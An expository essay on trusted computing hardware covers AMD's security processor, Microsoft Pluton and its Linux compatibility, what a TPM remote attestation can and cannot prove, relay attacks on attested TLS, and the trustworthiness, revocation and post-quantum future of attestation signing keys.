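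AMD has built an equivalent, the Platform Security Processor, into its chips since about 2013. It is a small Arm processor on the same silicon as the main processors, and they cannot start until it has run. It provides a firmware TPM, and a PC maker can permanently record a signing key in it so that only approved firmware will start, much as with Boot Guard. AMD has also refused to publish the code. In 2018 the Israeli company CTS Labs announced several flaws in AMD's security processor. Independent experts confirmed the flaws but considered them less serious than CTS Labs had claimed, because an attacker would already need administrator access to exploit them. Someone who buys an AMD machine to avoid Intel's engine therefore still gets the arrangement EFF objected to.

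### Pluton's design

Microsoft announced Pluton with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm on 17 November 2020. According to Microsoft (2020), the company had first used the technology in its Xbox consoles and in Azure Sphere, its platform for securing internet-connected devices. Tom's Hardware gives AMD part of the credit because AMD made the custom Xbox processors in which the approach began.

Pluton was first designed for a game console, which has to resist physical attack by an owner who wants to run copied games. Microsoft had not required NGSCB to resist physical attack. Microsoft now says that on PCs with Pluton, information is much harder to extract, even for an attacker with "complete physical possession of the PC". Microsoft is referring to thieves, but the same protection also works against the PC's owner.

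A separate TPM has an exposed connection to the processor, which was the physical weakness Microsoft most wanted to remove. Windows Central's *Microsoft, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm will use tech pioneered on the Xbox One* describes attacks on this connection as a main reason for Pluton. Pluton is inside the processor, so a thief has no connection to reach on the motherboard. It can act as a standard TPM, so BitLocker and other existing software can use it.

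Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs had already removed the exposed connection, so removing it would not alone have justified a new processor. The larger change is that Microsoft writes Pluton's firmware and can deliver it through Windows Update, while AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build the hardware. When the PC starts, Pluton loads a copy of the firmware from storage on the motherboard. Windows can then load a newer copy from Windows Update when it starts. Microsoft can also update the copy on the motherboard through the usual route for firmware updates.

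Microsoft can send a fix for Pluton straight to any PC that runs Windows, even if the manufacturer no longer supports that PC. This addresses the problem that delayed repairs in 2017. Microsoft can also add functions this way after the sale, and it says in its documentation that it will deliver features beyond those in the TPM standard.

Microsoft has also tried to reduce the number of flaws in Pluton's firmware. Since 2024, the firmware on new AMD and Intel systems has used a foundation written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind flaws like those in the Management Engine. *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor for Windows 11* says that the foundation uses Tock, an open-source operating system, and that Microsoft published the changes it made to run Tock on Intel's hardware. Outsiders can examine that part, though not necessarily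 the rest of the firmware.

Attestation is one of Pluton's intended uses. Microsoft gives the example of a company that lets a PC open its documents only if the PC can show that it is healthy. The company's management service needs a start-up record that malware can't alter, and it needs that record every time, because an employee whose TPM fails to respond can't start work. Microsoft presents Pluton's close integration with its own services as a way to make this more reliable. Any TPM can supply the record, so Pluton mostly adds reliability here.

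### Which PCs have it

Pluton spread slowly. The first PCs with it were Lenovo's ThinkPad Z13 and Z16, announced in January 2022 with AMD processors. ITPro's *What is the Microsoft Pluton security processor?* reports that Intel left Pluton out of its twelfth-generation chips and that Dell decided against using it. heise's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core* reports that in 2020 Intel had promised only to offer Pluton as an option.

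All three chip makers now supply it. Microsoft lists these families for Windows 11:

| Chip maker | Processors with Pluton |
|---|---|
| AMD | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000 and 9000; Ryzen AI |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V; Core Ultra Series 3; Core Series 3 |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3; Snapdragon X |

An Intel PC with Pluton still has a Management Engine. Pluton runs on separate hardware that Intel calls the Partner Security Engine.

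A PC with a listed processor may still have Pluton turned off. Thurrott's *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft's Pluton Processor by Default* reports that Lenovo shipped its 2022 AMD ThinkPads with Pluton off and let customers turn it on. Microsoft, however, said that Pluton would be enabled on all Copilot+ PCs, the line of Windows computers for AI features that it introduced in 2024. A PC maker can also enable Pluton but use a different TPM, so a buyer has to check both settings.

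### Garrett on the risk to free software

Many Linux users feared that Pluton would let Microsoft decide which operating systems a PC could run. Matthew Garrett, who has worked on Linux's support for Secure Boot, argued on his blog (mjg59, 2022) that the fear was misplaced because Microsoft already had simpler means that didn't need Pluton. It could require PC makers to remove the option to turn Secure Boot off, or it could change Windows to run only signed programs.

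An incident later that year was consistent with his argument. Garrett tried to start Linux on a ThinkPad Z13, one of the first laptops with Pluton, and it would not start because of Secure Boot. The laptop's default settings rejected software signed with the certificate that Microsoft provides for other companies' loaders, which most major versions of Linux use, according to OMG! Linux's *Lenovo's New AMD ThinkPads Only Boot Windows by Default*. Owners could change a setting to accept the certificate. Lenovo said Microsoft required the restrictive default, according to OMG! Linux's *Phew, You CAN Use Secure Boot Linux on New Lenovo ThinkPads*.

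In December, Garrett tested Pluton itself on the same model and described the results in *Quick update on Pluton and Linux* (2022). Pluton was off by default, and he was reasonably confident that this setting really disabled it, since the operating system could not detect it and the Windows drivers did not load. When he turned it on, it appeared as two devices. One was a TPM, which worked with Linux after he wrote a small patch. He could not tell what the other was for, because he found no program that used it, but it seemed to act only when the operating system sent it a command.

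The updates also depended on the operating system. Microsoft could not send new firmware directly to the chip, so people running Linux could decline it. Garrett concluded that Pluton "in its current form" was not a threat to free software.

His tests support that conclusion on the question he asked, whether Pluton could restrict or spy on someone running a free operating system. They covered one laptop with an AMD processor, and they could not rule out a function that nobody had yet used. They also did not address the other danger, that a service might refuse to deal with the machine. Garrett had already added a note to his January post acknowledging that he had glossed over remote attestation, which he called a potential threat to free software. An ordinary TPM can sign the same reports, so the threat exists without Pluton, but Pluton increases the number of PCs whose reports a service could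 demand and makes those reports harder for an owner with physical access to falsify.

### The three designs compared

| | Discrete TPM | Management Engine | Pluton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the firmware | The TPM's manufacturer | Intel | Microsoft |
| Can the owner switch it off? | Usually, in the PC's settings | No supported way | Yes on Lenovo's 2022 ThinkPads; elsewhere it depends on the PC maker |
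| Network access | None | Yes, through the chipset | None of its own that Garrett found; it works through the operating system |
| Can it block, or only report? | It reports and can withhold sealed keys | It can block: with Boot Guard, a PC rejects firmware its maker has not signed | As a TPM, it reports and can withhold sealed keys; its other functions are less clear |

Of the three, only the Management Engine is known to have both a network connection and the ability to stop a PC from starting. Anti-Theft Technology used both. Since Intel withdrew it, the engine's blocking has applied to firmware, and Boot Guard does not check which operating system or applications an owner runs.

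Pluton's entry in the last row could change because Microsoft can add functions through updates. Owners who run Linux can refuse those updates, as Garrett says, and their machines will continue to work. But a service that checks Pluton's firmware version could reject those machines as out of date, just as Intel expects streaming companies to reject PCs whose Management Engine keys it has revoked.

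## What a valid attestation proves about a personal device, and what it leaves open

A service that rejects a laptop because of its attestation draws a conclusion from a signed list of hashes. Even if the laptop's hardware works as designed and nobody has extracted a key from its TPM, the list supports fewer conclusions than many service operators would like.

*Principles of Remote Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2011) sets out five requirements for good attestation. The evidence should be fresh, reflecting the running system and not only the files on its disk. It should cover the whole system, and its meaning should be explicit. The computer should be able to limit what it reveals to each party, and the other party should have evidence that the mechanism is trustworthy. If the hardware is sound, a TPM quote comes from a trustworthy mechanism, but it is weak on freshness, coverage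 and meaning.

### The exact content of the proof

Suppose a bank has checked a laptop's quote and replayed the event log successfully. It then knows that a genuine TPM signed the quote after the bank chose the nonce, and that the selected registers held the signed values when it signed. It also knows that since those registers last reset, the TPM had received exactly the hashes in the log, in the order the log gives for each register.

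A valid quote confirms the order of log entries only within a register. If the log lists a driver's hash for register 2 and then a loader's hash for register 4, someone could swap the two entries and the replay would still succeed, because neither register's value depends on the other.

The registers also protect only the hashes in the log. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an article about using measured boot on large numbers of machines, points out that the hashes do not cover the log's event types and descriptions. Someone could label an unfamiliar hash "antivirus driver" without changing any signed value, so the bank has to look up the hash and ignore the label.

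The TPM can also receive the hash of a program that the laptop never runs, because the TPM records whatever other software sends it. The bank therefore has to check the log in order from the start, relying on each program it recognises to have measured the next one correctly. If the bank doesn't recognise a program, it can't rely on any later entry, because that program could have sent the TPM the hash of an antivirus driver that it never started.

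It is harder to prove that a program didn't run than that it did. A game company may want to know that a player isn't running a cheating program, but a log with no entry for such a program helps only if every stage recorded everything it started. On an ordinary PC, the measurements stop soon after the operating system loads, so a program the player opens later leaves no entry.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets a suitably modest goal for attestation, which is that it should assure an administrator that the device's software and configuration were authentic and unmodified "when the device started". The guidance is for routers and similar equipment, and it leaves out sleep modes because such equipment rarely sleeps. Laptops sleep often, and an owner who just closes the lid every evening may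 go weeks without a restart.

### Changes after the software has loaded

Suppose the laptop starts at 9:00 with software the bank accepts. At 10:00 its owner opens a web page that exploits a flaw in the browser and another in Windows, and an attacker takes control of the operating system. The attack changes programs that are already in memory, so nothing sends a new hash to the TPM. When the bank requests a quote at 11:00, the nonce and the signature are new, but the register values are the same as before the attack.

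In *Attestation in Trusted Computing*, Lee-Thorp (2010) concluded that applying attestation directly to a running system doesn't give adequate assurance and doesn't scale. In 2024, Fedorkow and colleagues still left continuous checking of a computer's memory out of their guidance, treating it as a research problem.

In *Remote Attestation*, a guide for people who run fleets of servers, Wisehart (2026) accepts that attestation covers only start-up and leaves later attacks to other security software. Attestation can at least prove that this software was present and started. Wisehart adds that in a correctly built system, an attack will not survive a restart, or can at most disable the machine. That is plausible for a server whose measurements cover its entire file system. On a personal computer, however, many programs start after the owner logs in and aren't measured. Malware among them can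 return after every restart without changing the quote. A restart also doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in.

An owner who wants an approved system to behave differently can exploit a known flaw in it after it has started, and the next quote will still match the bank's list.

### Identity without quality

A matching hash identifies a program, such as Fredrikson's loader, but does not show whether it is flawed. If a researcher announces the loader's flaw on Tuesday, the laptop's quote that day will contain the same register values as Monday's, even though the bank now knows about the flaw.

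According to Fedorkow and colleagues, attestation can reliably indicate that a device is using known, unaltered software, but the device's owner has to decide whether it is the right software for the job. The same log entry can also have different interpretations. Some administrators treat starting a machine from a removable drive as a security violation, while others use it as an approved way to repair the machine. A bank checking a stranger's laptop has to choose between these interpretations without knowing what the owner was doing.

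In *Turtles All The Way Down*, McCune, Perrig and colleagues describe a gap between a list of program identities and "the nebulous notion called trust". They add that a list of installed software doesn't show how the programs interact. For example, a bank might have good reason to accept both a remote-assistance tool and a password manager. But if both are on the same laptop, a fraudster who talks the owner into a support session could read the owner's passwords.

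### Approved programs that run unapproved code

Many ordinary programs run other code, which a hash of the program does not cover. A Python interpreter has the same hash whether its script sorts photographs or sends every document on the disk to a stranger. A browser runs code from each website the owner visits. An approved copy of Windows can host a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs an unapproved operating system. Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011) warn in *Logical Attestation* that hashes taken at launch do not adequately describe programs whose behaviour depends on their input.

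Graphics drivers have the same property. The driver passes calculations from whatever program the owner runs to the graphics processor, and its hash is the same whether the owner is playing a game, editing film or training a neural network.

Microsoft's engineers proposed that Palladium should include an interpreter's script in the interpreter's identity. That works for a fixed script in a file, but not when the owner types commands one at a time or a program downloads new code every few seconds. The verifier would also need a reference value for every script anyone might reasonably write.

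If a bank adds an interpreter to a list of 200 approved programs, it accepts nearly everything the device owner's user account can do, including most of what it left off the list. The bank could exclude interpreters, browsers and virtual machines, but it would then reject almost every personal computer in use.

### Which machine answered

A valid quote shows that a genuine machine produced it, but that may not be the machine the verifier is communicating with. Suppose a customer has one laptop with a home-built operating system and another with standard Windows. The bank sends its nonce to the first laptop, which passes it to the second. The second laptop's TPM signs a quote, and the first laptop returns it to the bank. The signature, nonce and log all pass the bank's checks, even though the quote came from the second laptop and the bank is connected to the first.

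Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this substitution on routers by giving each device two certified keys in the same TPM. One key identifies the device at the end of the network connection and the other signs its quotes. Both certificates contain the device's serial number, so the verifier can check whether the keys belong to the same device. The method suits routers because their identity doesn't need to be private. A laptop that used it with every service would give all of them the same permanent identifier, which anonymous attestation was meant to avoid.

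Researchers have found the same weakness in connections to cloud servers. Many of these servers process private data in a trusted execution environment. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks an attestation from the server, usually as part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The combination is called attested TLS.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several colleagues examined such protocols with formal methods, which search a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar reports that two leading designs, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard, allowed diversion attacks, in which someone silently redirects the connection to a different machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that this is possible when two machines run software with identical measurements, because the evidence then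 contains nothing to distinguish them.

The later work concerned relay attacks, in which the customer's software checks evidence from a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection while the two sides are still setting it up. Three tied the evidence to the first secret the two sides share. None tied it to the keys that later encrypt the customer's data, and all seven allowed relay attacks. The researchers think that attesting during set-up may never be enough by itself.

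The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A security firm's extensive review of Meta's system had not found the problem. In July 2026, the draft standard's authors withdrew it, and an industry group archived its own sample implementation after declaring it vulnerable.

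Anjuna sells software for such servers. Its reply, *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. This is a fair description, since every signature in a relay attack is genuine. But a genuine signature does not prove which machine will receive a customer's private messages, and customers who send them to a server need to know that.

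Sardar proposes attesting after the two sides have set up the connection, a design still under formal analysis. *TEE Anchor* would instead prove which organisation owns the server, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would use a TPM to tie the protected software to one physical machine in a data centre. Both proposals depend on a company that keeps known machines in guarded buildings. An employer could vouch for its laptops in a similar way, though it would know less about where they were. Usually nobody can vouch for a computer that someone bought in a shop.

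McCune and colleagues describe a related problem for the customer, using the example of a bank and a home computer. The bank checks the computer, finds malware and refuses service, but the customer can learn this only from the computer's screen, which the malware controls. The malware could report that the check succeeded, show a false login page and record the password. They suggested a small USB device that would check the computer and show a green or red light. They wanted it connected by cable because the customer could not tell which computer a wireless device was checking. They conceded that the computer at the end of the cable might still pass the request to another computer.

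### A second computer

Suppose the bank solves this problem and can be sure the approved laptop is the machine at the other end. The customer may also own an old desktop that has no TPM and never contacts the bank, and nothing the desktop does can change the laptop's quote.

A rule about one machine is much easier to check than a rule about a person. An examination board might require candidates to use a laptop that runs only the board's software. The laptop's quote can show that this software started, but a candidate could still look up answers on a phone. To check the candidate, the board would have to watch the room. A company can ensure that its documents open only on approved laptops, but an employee can still photograph the screen.

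Refusing service does not affect the second computer either, unless that computer also needs something from the service. An authority would need a complete list of a person's computers before it could demand quotes from all of them, and no TPM can supply that list.

### Acceptable states that multiply and expire

A verifier that compares register values directly needs a reference value for every acceptable combination of software. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two loaders, four versions of the operating-system core and three versions of the files that Linux uses while starting. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 acceptable combinations for one hardware model and 360 for five, and a bank's customers own far more than five models.

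The number grows even faster if the machine also measures programs after start-up. McCune and colleagues point out that it matters both which programs run and in what order. Ten installed programs, each starting at most once, allow 9,864,101 possible histories. Even the early part of start-up can vary, because the same firmware may set up the same devices in a different order from one day to the next.

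A verifier can avoid most of this multiplication by checking each entry in the event log separately. For the fleet with 72 combinations, it then needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 hashes. Intel's, Google's and Microsoft's attestation services for cloud customers all check properties of the log instead of matching whole register values.

The verifier still has to know what the twelve hashes should be. As of April 2026 there was no public database of good measurements. Guidance by Fedorkow and colleagues requires software suppliers to publish signed reference values, but manufacturers don't have to follow it, and most do not. A log entry for a piece of firmware often gives only its address in memory and its size. Dell adds configuration data to register 6 in formats it has not documented. Garrett, in *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, found that some manufacturers published a value for register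 0 in their firmware update notes, though a verifier would need the separate measurements behind it. Most organisations therefore measure machines they believe to be clean and use the results as their list, which a bank can't do for laptops it has never seen.

Lists also go out of date. Suppose that on Tuesday a manufacturer releases firmware that fixes a serious flaw, and the bank adds the new hash on Friday. For three days the bank turns away the customers who updated promptly and admits those who still have the flaw. If it then removes the old hash at once, it turns away everyone who has not yet updated.

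Judging code by its signer avoids much of this work, but the vendor then decides what the bank accepts. This approach also disadvantages owners who build their own operating system. No vendor signs their software, so the bank can't tell whether to trust their machines, even though they may be safer than most.

Reference values would be easier to share and check if they were kept in a public record that nobody could secretly alter. Google already keeps such a record for the software it installs on its Pixel phones. For PC firmware, many competing manufacturers would have to do the same.

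### Measuring while the machine runs

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is the most established way to continue measurement after start-up. It hashes each program before running it and extends the hash into register 10. If malware arrives as a new program at 10:00, a quote signed at 11:00 reflects its hash.

IMA makes the list of acceptable states much longer. A log may have thousands of entries in an unpredictable order, and the verifier needs a reference value for every program. Each verifier can also see from the log what the owner has been running, which many people would consider private. IMA does not detect an attack that changes only a program already in memory, and it cannot measure a command that the owner types into an interpreter.

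Control-flow attestation addresses attacks on running programs. The developer modifies a program so that it records the path it takes through its own code. The verifier compares this record with a map of the paths the program should be able to take. If an attacker makes the program jump to an instruction it could not normally reach from its current position, the record won't match the map. An attacker who only changes the program's data, such as the account number in a payment, may leave the path unchanged. The method works only for programs modified in this way, and each version requires its own map.

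Each such method adds its own evidence format, which the verifier needs code to interpret. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that accepts this code from the attesting machine and runs it in isolation, and tests it with several kinds of hardware evidence and one control-flow scheme. The verifier must still decide which code to trust, so it checks the code's hash or signature against reference values. Supporting a new format then requires adding a reference value instead of changing the verifier's software.

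### Attesting to properties instead of hashes

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed reporting a computer's security properties instead of the exact software it runs. A bank might require that the disk is encrypted and that programs cannot read one another's memory. A trusted certifier examines systems and certifies those with these properties. A customer's laptop can then prove that it runs a certified system without revealing which one, so the bank cannot tell Windows from a little-known version of Linux if both are certified.

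The certifier takes over most of the work of maintaining the list, and because one certifier can serve many banks, there is less work overall. But the certifier has to examine every update, and an owner with a home-built system would have to pay for an examination or go without a certificate. There are also properties that no certifier can establish, such as that Windows contains no exploitable flaws.

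*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposes that a language virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs, attest to what a program does. The virtual machine carries out each of the program's instructions, so it can track where data goes and block forbidden uses. The verifier checks the virtual machine's hash, then relies on its claims about the program. This approach covers only programs written for that virtual machine, and a flaw in the virtual machine undermines every claim it makes.

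Sirer and colleagues went furthest, using statements in formal logic that name whoever is responsible for each claim. They distinguish three reasons to trust a program: someone has vouched for it, an analysis has shown that it cannot do certain things, or another program has altered it so that it cannot. In one of their examples, a program needs to read a confidential file, and the file's owner wants assurance that the program won't leak the contents to the disk or the network. An analyser traces every communication channel from the program, including channels through other programs. If none leads to the disk or the network, the analyser issues a statement saying so, and the program gets access regardless of its hash.

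The researchers had to write a new operating system for this, called Nexus, which is different from Microsoft's nexus. Checks were fast, taking about a thousandth of a second, or far less if the system had saved the result. A harder problem is that a true statement can become false. Somebody who was using less than 80% of their storage when the system issued the statement may be using 90% when another program relies on it. Nexus can get a current answer in such cases, but only about things that some part of the system can observe.

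Sirer and colleagues trace much of the public hostility towards trusted computing to the use of hashes. That explains the complaint that services would force people to use particular programs, but it does not answer Stallman's objection that the computer would obey someone else. A film company could still require every player on every operating system to have the property "does not save copies". Owners could choose among more programs, but all of them would enforce the same rule.

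### Smaller systems and locked systems

Another approach is to attest to less software. A trusted execution environment may hold one small program with a single predictable measurement, so the verifier can require an exact match. In the NGSCB bank transfer, the bank would similarly have relied on the nexus and a small agent and ignored Windows.

However, the bank then learns nothing about the rest of the laptop. That is acceptable if the bank only wants to protect a payment, but such a limited attestation doesn't help a game company find cheating programs elsewhere on the machine. Developers also have to divide their programs in two, which many refused to do for NGSCB.

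A locked system instead restricts the whole machine. Suppose a tablet runs only applications that its manufacturer has signed, and the manufacturer signs no interpreters or virtual machines. A quote showing that the tablet's operating system started unaltered then supports conclusions about programs that start later, because the operating system would have blocked any that the manufacturer hadn't signed. These conclusions are strong but not certain, because someone could still defeat the restriction by exploiting a flaw after start-up.

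The same short list of hashes is therefore better evidence about a locked tablet than about a PC. On a PC, the approved operating system lets the owner do almost anything, so knowing that it started rules out very little. To draw firmer conclusions about what owners do, a verifier has to require systems that restrict them more.

### One laptop and its quote

Suppose a customer starts a Windows laptop on Monday and then only puts it to sleep between uses. On Thursday the bank sends a nonce and receives a quote and a log. The signature is valid, the replay succeeds, and every hash is on the bank's list. The log includes an antivirus driver and shows that Secure Boot was on. The customer also has a Python interpreter and an old desktop computer.

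The conclusions in the left column assume that the hardware and keys are sound and that the first measurement is accurate. Entries on the same subject are side by side.

| The bank may conclude | The bank may not conclude |
|---|---|
| A genuine TPM signed these register values on Thursday, after the bank chose its nonce. | The software in memory on Thursday is the same as on Monday. |
| Since its last restart, that TPM had received these hashes, in this order within each register. | The log's descriptions of the hashes are accurate. |
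| The machine with that TPM started unaltered copies of firmware and Windows versions on the bank's list. | Those versions have no flaws that an attacker or the owner could exploit. |
| The antivirus driver loaded during start-up. | The driver is still working, or the machine has no malware. |
| Secure Boot was on during start-up. | The customer has run only approved programs since then. |
| Some machine in an acceptable state answered the request. | That machine is the one at the other end of the connection, unless the protocol reliably ties the two together. |
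| | The customer is not using the desktop for whatever the bank forbids on the laptop. |

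## How far the signing key can be trusted

A bank that accepts a laptop's quote assumes that the private key used to sign it exists only inside one genuine TPM. The bank cannot test this assumption. Anyone with a copy of the key could use it on any computer to sign a description of an unaltered Windows laptop. The bank's nonce would not prevent this, because the copied key can also sign a new nonce.

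### From the factory to the quote

The TPM's manufacturer uses a root key to certify one or more issuing keys. In the factory, it signs each TPM's endorsement certificate with an issuing key. The authority that later certifies the laptop's attestation key checks the manufacturer's signature, and the bank checks only the authority's signature.

Each check shows only that the holder of one key signed a statement about the next key. No signature can show that the manufacturer kept no copy of the TPM's secrets, that the chip made its keys from good random numbers, or that it will never release those keys. The bank has to trust the manufacturer on these points. A laboratory may have tested the design, but it did not test the chip in this customer's laptop.

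Someone who copies one TPM's attestation key can imitate that TPM, but someone who copies the manufacturer's issuing key can certify any number of keys that were never in a TPM. Each of those keys would appear to belong to a different new laptop, so the bank could not find the fakes by looking for duplicates. The manufacturer would have to revoke the issuing key, which would also invalidate all the certificates it had signed for genuine TPMs.

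A signing method that uses no certificate authority can still depend on the phone's manufacturer. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (Diikun, 2026) describes a way for two people to sign a document with their phones, without a network connection or a certificate authority. Each phone gives the other an attestation that its signing key was created in genuine security hardware. The security proof assumes that the hardware never leaks a key and that the verifier already has the manufacturer's authentic root certificate. A verifier can check Apple's attestations offline with a stored copy of Apple's root certificate, but has to contact Google's service to check attestations from Play Integrity.

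Diikun also warns that app developers can obtain attestations meant only for testing, which do not carry the full hardware guarantee. The manufacturer marks them, but a verifier that doesn't check for the mark will accept them as real.

Attestation lets the bank trust a few manufacturers instead of whatever software each customer's laptop is running. This is usually a good exchange for the bank, since a manufacturer has a reputation to protect and a customer's laptop may have malware. But a mistake by one manufacturer can affect millions of laptops at once.

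### Faults in genuine hardware

The Management Engine flaws that Intel disclosed in November 2017 cast doubt on attestations from genuine Intel hardware. A more recent flaw affected YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to websites. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) cites a 2024 advisory from the manufacturer, Yubico, about a side-channel flaw in a component from Infineon, which also makes TPMs. The component leaked information about a secret while calculating with it. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after Yubico has programmed it, so owners who wanted a hardware fix had to replace the device.

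The manufacturer's signature on a TPM's certificate still verifies after a flaw in the TPM is disclosed, so whoever runs the verifier has to read the advisory and change the verifier's rules. The verifier can reject the affected models, which it can usually recognise from their endorsement certificates. If an update exists, the verifier also needs a way to tell which TPMs have received it, because the certificate may still give the firmware version from the factory. TPMs that support the Trusted Computing Group's newer method can prove their current version.

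A prompt update stops further leaks but can't protect a key that somebody has already copied, so an affected device may also need a new key and a new certificate. A vendor can identify the products that have a flaw but generally can't tell how many keys people copied before it was fixed.

### Owners with the device in hand

Researchers have recovered private keys from genuine security hardware in their possession. Whether this breaks a vendor's promise depends on the product.

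Microsoft excluded physical attacks from the threats that NGSCB and virtualization-based security were meant to stop. For Pluton, it promises only that extraction is much harder. Intel and AMD have both said that some physical attacks fall outside the protection they offer for trusted execution environments in their server processors.

A service that uses such hardware to check up on owners may therefore be relying on protection that the vendor never promised.

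How much this matters depends on what a copied key is worth. Suppose extracting one costs $20,000, and people will pay $50 each to make an unapproved computer pass as an approved one. The seller needs 400 buyers to break even. If a bank allows at most five accounts per key, the seller can earn only $250 from that bank's customers, and will lose money unless the key can also be used with many other services. The bank can enforce this limit only if it can tell when two quotes come from the same key.

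### Cutting off a leaked key

Revoking a key means telling verifiers to stop accepting it, but someone first has to notice that it has leaked. This is easy if the key is posted on the internet or appears in several countries within an hour. If an owner copies a key and quietly uses it on one other computer, the leak may never be noticed.

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 devices, each with its own attestation key, and one owner extracts a key and sells copies. Once the manufacturer learns which key was copied, it adds that key's certificate to a revocation list. Verifiers with an up-to-date list then reject the copies and the device the key came from, but still accept the other 99,999 devices.

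Now suppose that all 100,000 devices share one key. A manufacturer might choose this for privacy, because every device produces the same kind of signature and a verifier cannot tell one owner from another. But the key is then only as safe as the device of the most determined owner. If each owner independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting the key, the chance that at least one succeeds is

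1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

One successful attack on the shared key exposes every device, whereas with separate keys the same owners would expose one device on average. Once the shared key is exposed, verifiers must either accept the fakes or cut off the honest owners.

A bank might make this choice by comparing costs. Suppose it has 2,000 customers with these devices and would lose $80 on each one it turned away, or $160,000 in all. If each fake device costs it $500 in fraud, rejecting the key saves money only if the bank expects more than 320 fakes. Verifiers will therefore be slower to revoke a leaked key from a popular device than one from a rare device, which makes it more useful to a fraudster.

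Smaller groups reduce the problem. If only 1,000 devices share each key, revoking a key cuts off at most 999 honest owners, but each owner is hidden among 1,000 people instead of 100,000. The manufacturer could also send replacement keys, as Intel does when it updates the Management Engine, but it needs some other way to recognise its devices. If the shared key is their only secret, a fake with a copy of it can request a replacement as convincingly as a real device.

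Direct anonymous attestation avoids the shared key. Each device has its own secret but proves only that it belongs to the group. If a stolen secret becomes public, a verifier can test each proof against it and reject those that match, without affecting any other device. The verifier can't run this test if the thief keeps the secret private.

The bank can still find some copies of the stolen secret if it makes every device use one fixed label, because it then sees what appears to be one laptop opening 500 accounts. But if the thief's 500 buyers each use a different service, and each service has its own label, no service sees anything unusual. Comparing records would not help, because the same secret produces a different pseudonym for each label. This also prevents a bank and a pharmacy from recognising that they have the same customer.

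Intel's anonymous scheme for the Management Engine was a partial remedy because Intel could revoke a chip by listing one of its signatures. Every other chip in the group then had to prove that it had not made the listed signature, so honest devices had more work to do as the list grew. Someone also had to know that a signature was fraudulent before it could be listed.

### Algorithms that age

A key can also stop being secret without leaving the chip, if someone calculates the private half from the public half. An endorsement key's public half is in its certificate, and the private half is safe only because nobody knows a practical way to do that calculation. A large quantum computer could make the calculation practical, and so could a mathematical discovery that let an ordinary computer do it.

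If that happened, all the keys that use the broken algorithm would fail together, even though the manufacturer had given each of its 100,000 devices a separate key. Verifiers would have the same choice as with a leaked shared key. If the manufacturer's root key used that algorithm, an attacker could forge endorsement certificates too.

If someone calculated a TPM's private endorsement key, the device's owner would lose less than the services that check the device. TPM 2.0 protects sealed data mainly with symmetric encryption, under secrets that never leave the TPM, so the endorsement key alone would not let an attacker decrypt the owner's disk.

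The Trusted Computing Group estimates that more than a billion devices include its technologies and warns that attestation keys may need to stay secure for decades (*New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness*, 2026). A key must stay secure for as long as any verifier accepts its signatures, even though a single quote needs to be secure for only a few minutes because a verifier will not accept its nonce again.

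The Trusted Computing Group's guidance, published on 24 August 2026, defines two kinds of TPM by their support for post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. According to the group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026), a "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of its profile for PCs, including the requirements for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not meet the profile yet, but its owner can securely upgrade it to do so. Poireault (2026), in *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims*, reports that the group brought together almost 90 contributors in March 2026 to develop the profile, including people from Intel, Google and Microsoft.

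The upgrade must itself be safe from quantum attacks. A TPM accepts new firmware only with its manufacturer's signature. If a quantum computer could break the signature algorithm, an attacker could forge the signature and install firmware that exposed the TPM's keys.

The new algorithms also produce larger signatures. According to D'Onghia and Lioy, an ML-DSA signature takes between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, whereas a signature with P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, takes 64 bytes. They add that ML-DSA is vulnerable to side-channel attacks unless engineers implement it carefully, and a TPM has to resist such attacks from people with physical access to it. For signing firmware, they prefer methods that depend only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer.

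The Trusted Computing Group names no models in either category, and in August it had not yet opened a certification programme for them, so owners have to ask the manufacturer whether their existing TPM can meet the profile. Two Infineon chips, the SLB 9672 and SLB 9673, already accept updates with post-quantum signatures, according to *PQC updates for TPM 2.0 systems using EnactTrust*, an article about a product for managing such updates. These signatures protect the updates, but the chips may still lack the memory and speed to run the new algorithms themselves. According to the article, a newer chip, the SLB 9678, should gain full support over several updates.

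Firmware TPMs may be easier to upgrade because they run on larger processors, and Pluton's updates don't have to wait for the PC's manufacturer. But the vendor must still decide that adding the algorithms to products it has already sold is worth the work.

An upgraded TPM also needs a certificate for its new endorsement key. Before signing one, the manufacturer has to be sure that the key is in a genuine TPM. The obvious evidence is the old endorsement key, but that works only while the old key is secure. If the manufacturer waits until somebody has broken the old algorithm, it will need another secret installed at the factory to tell its own TPMs from fakes. If there isn't one, it may have to replace the hardware.

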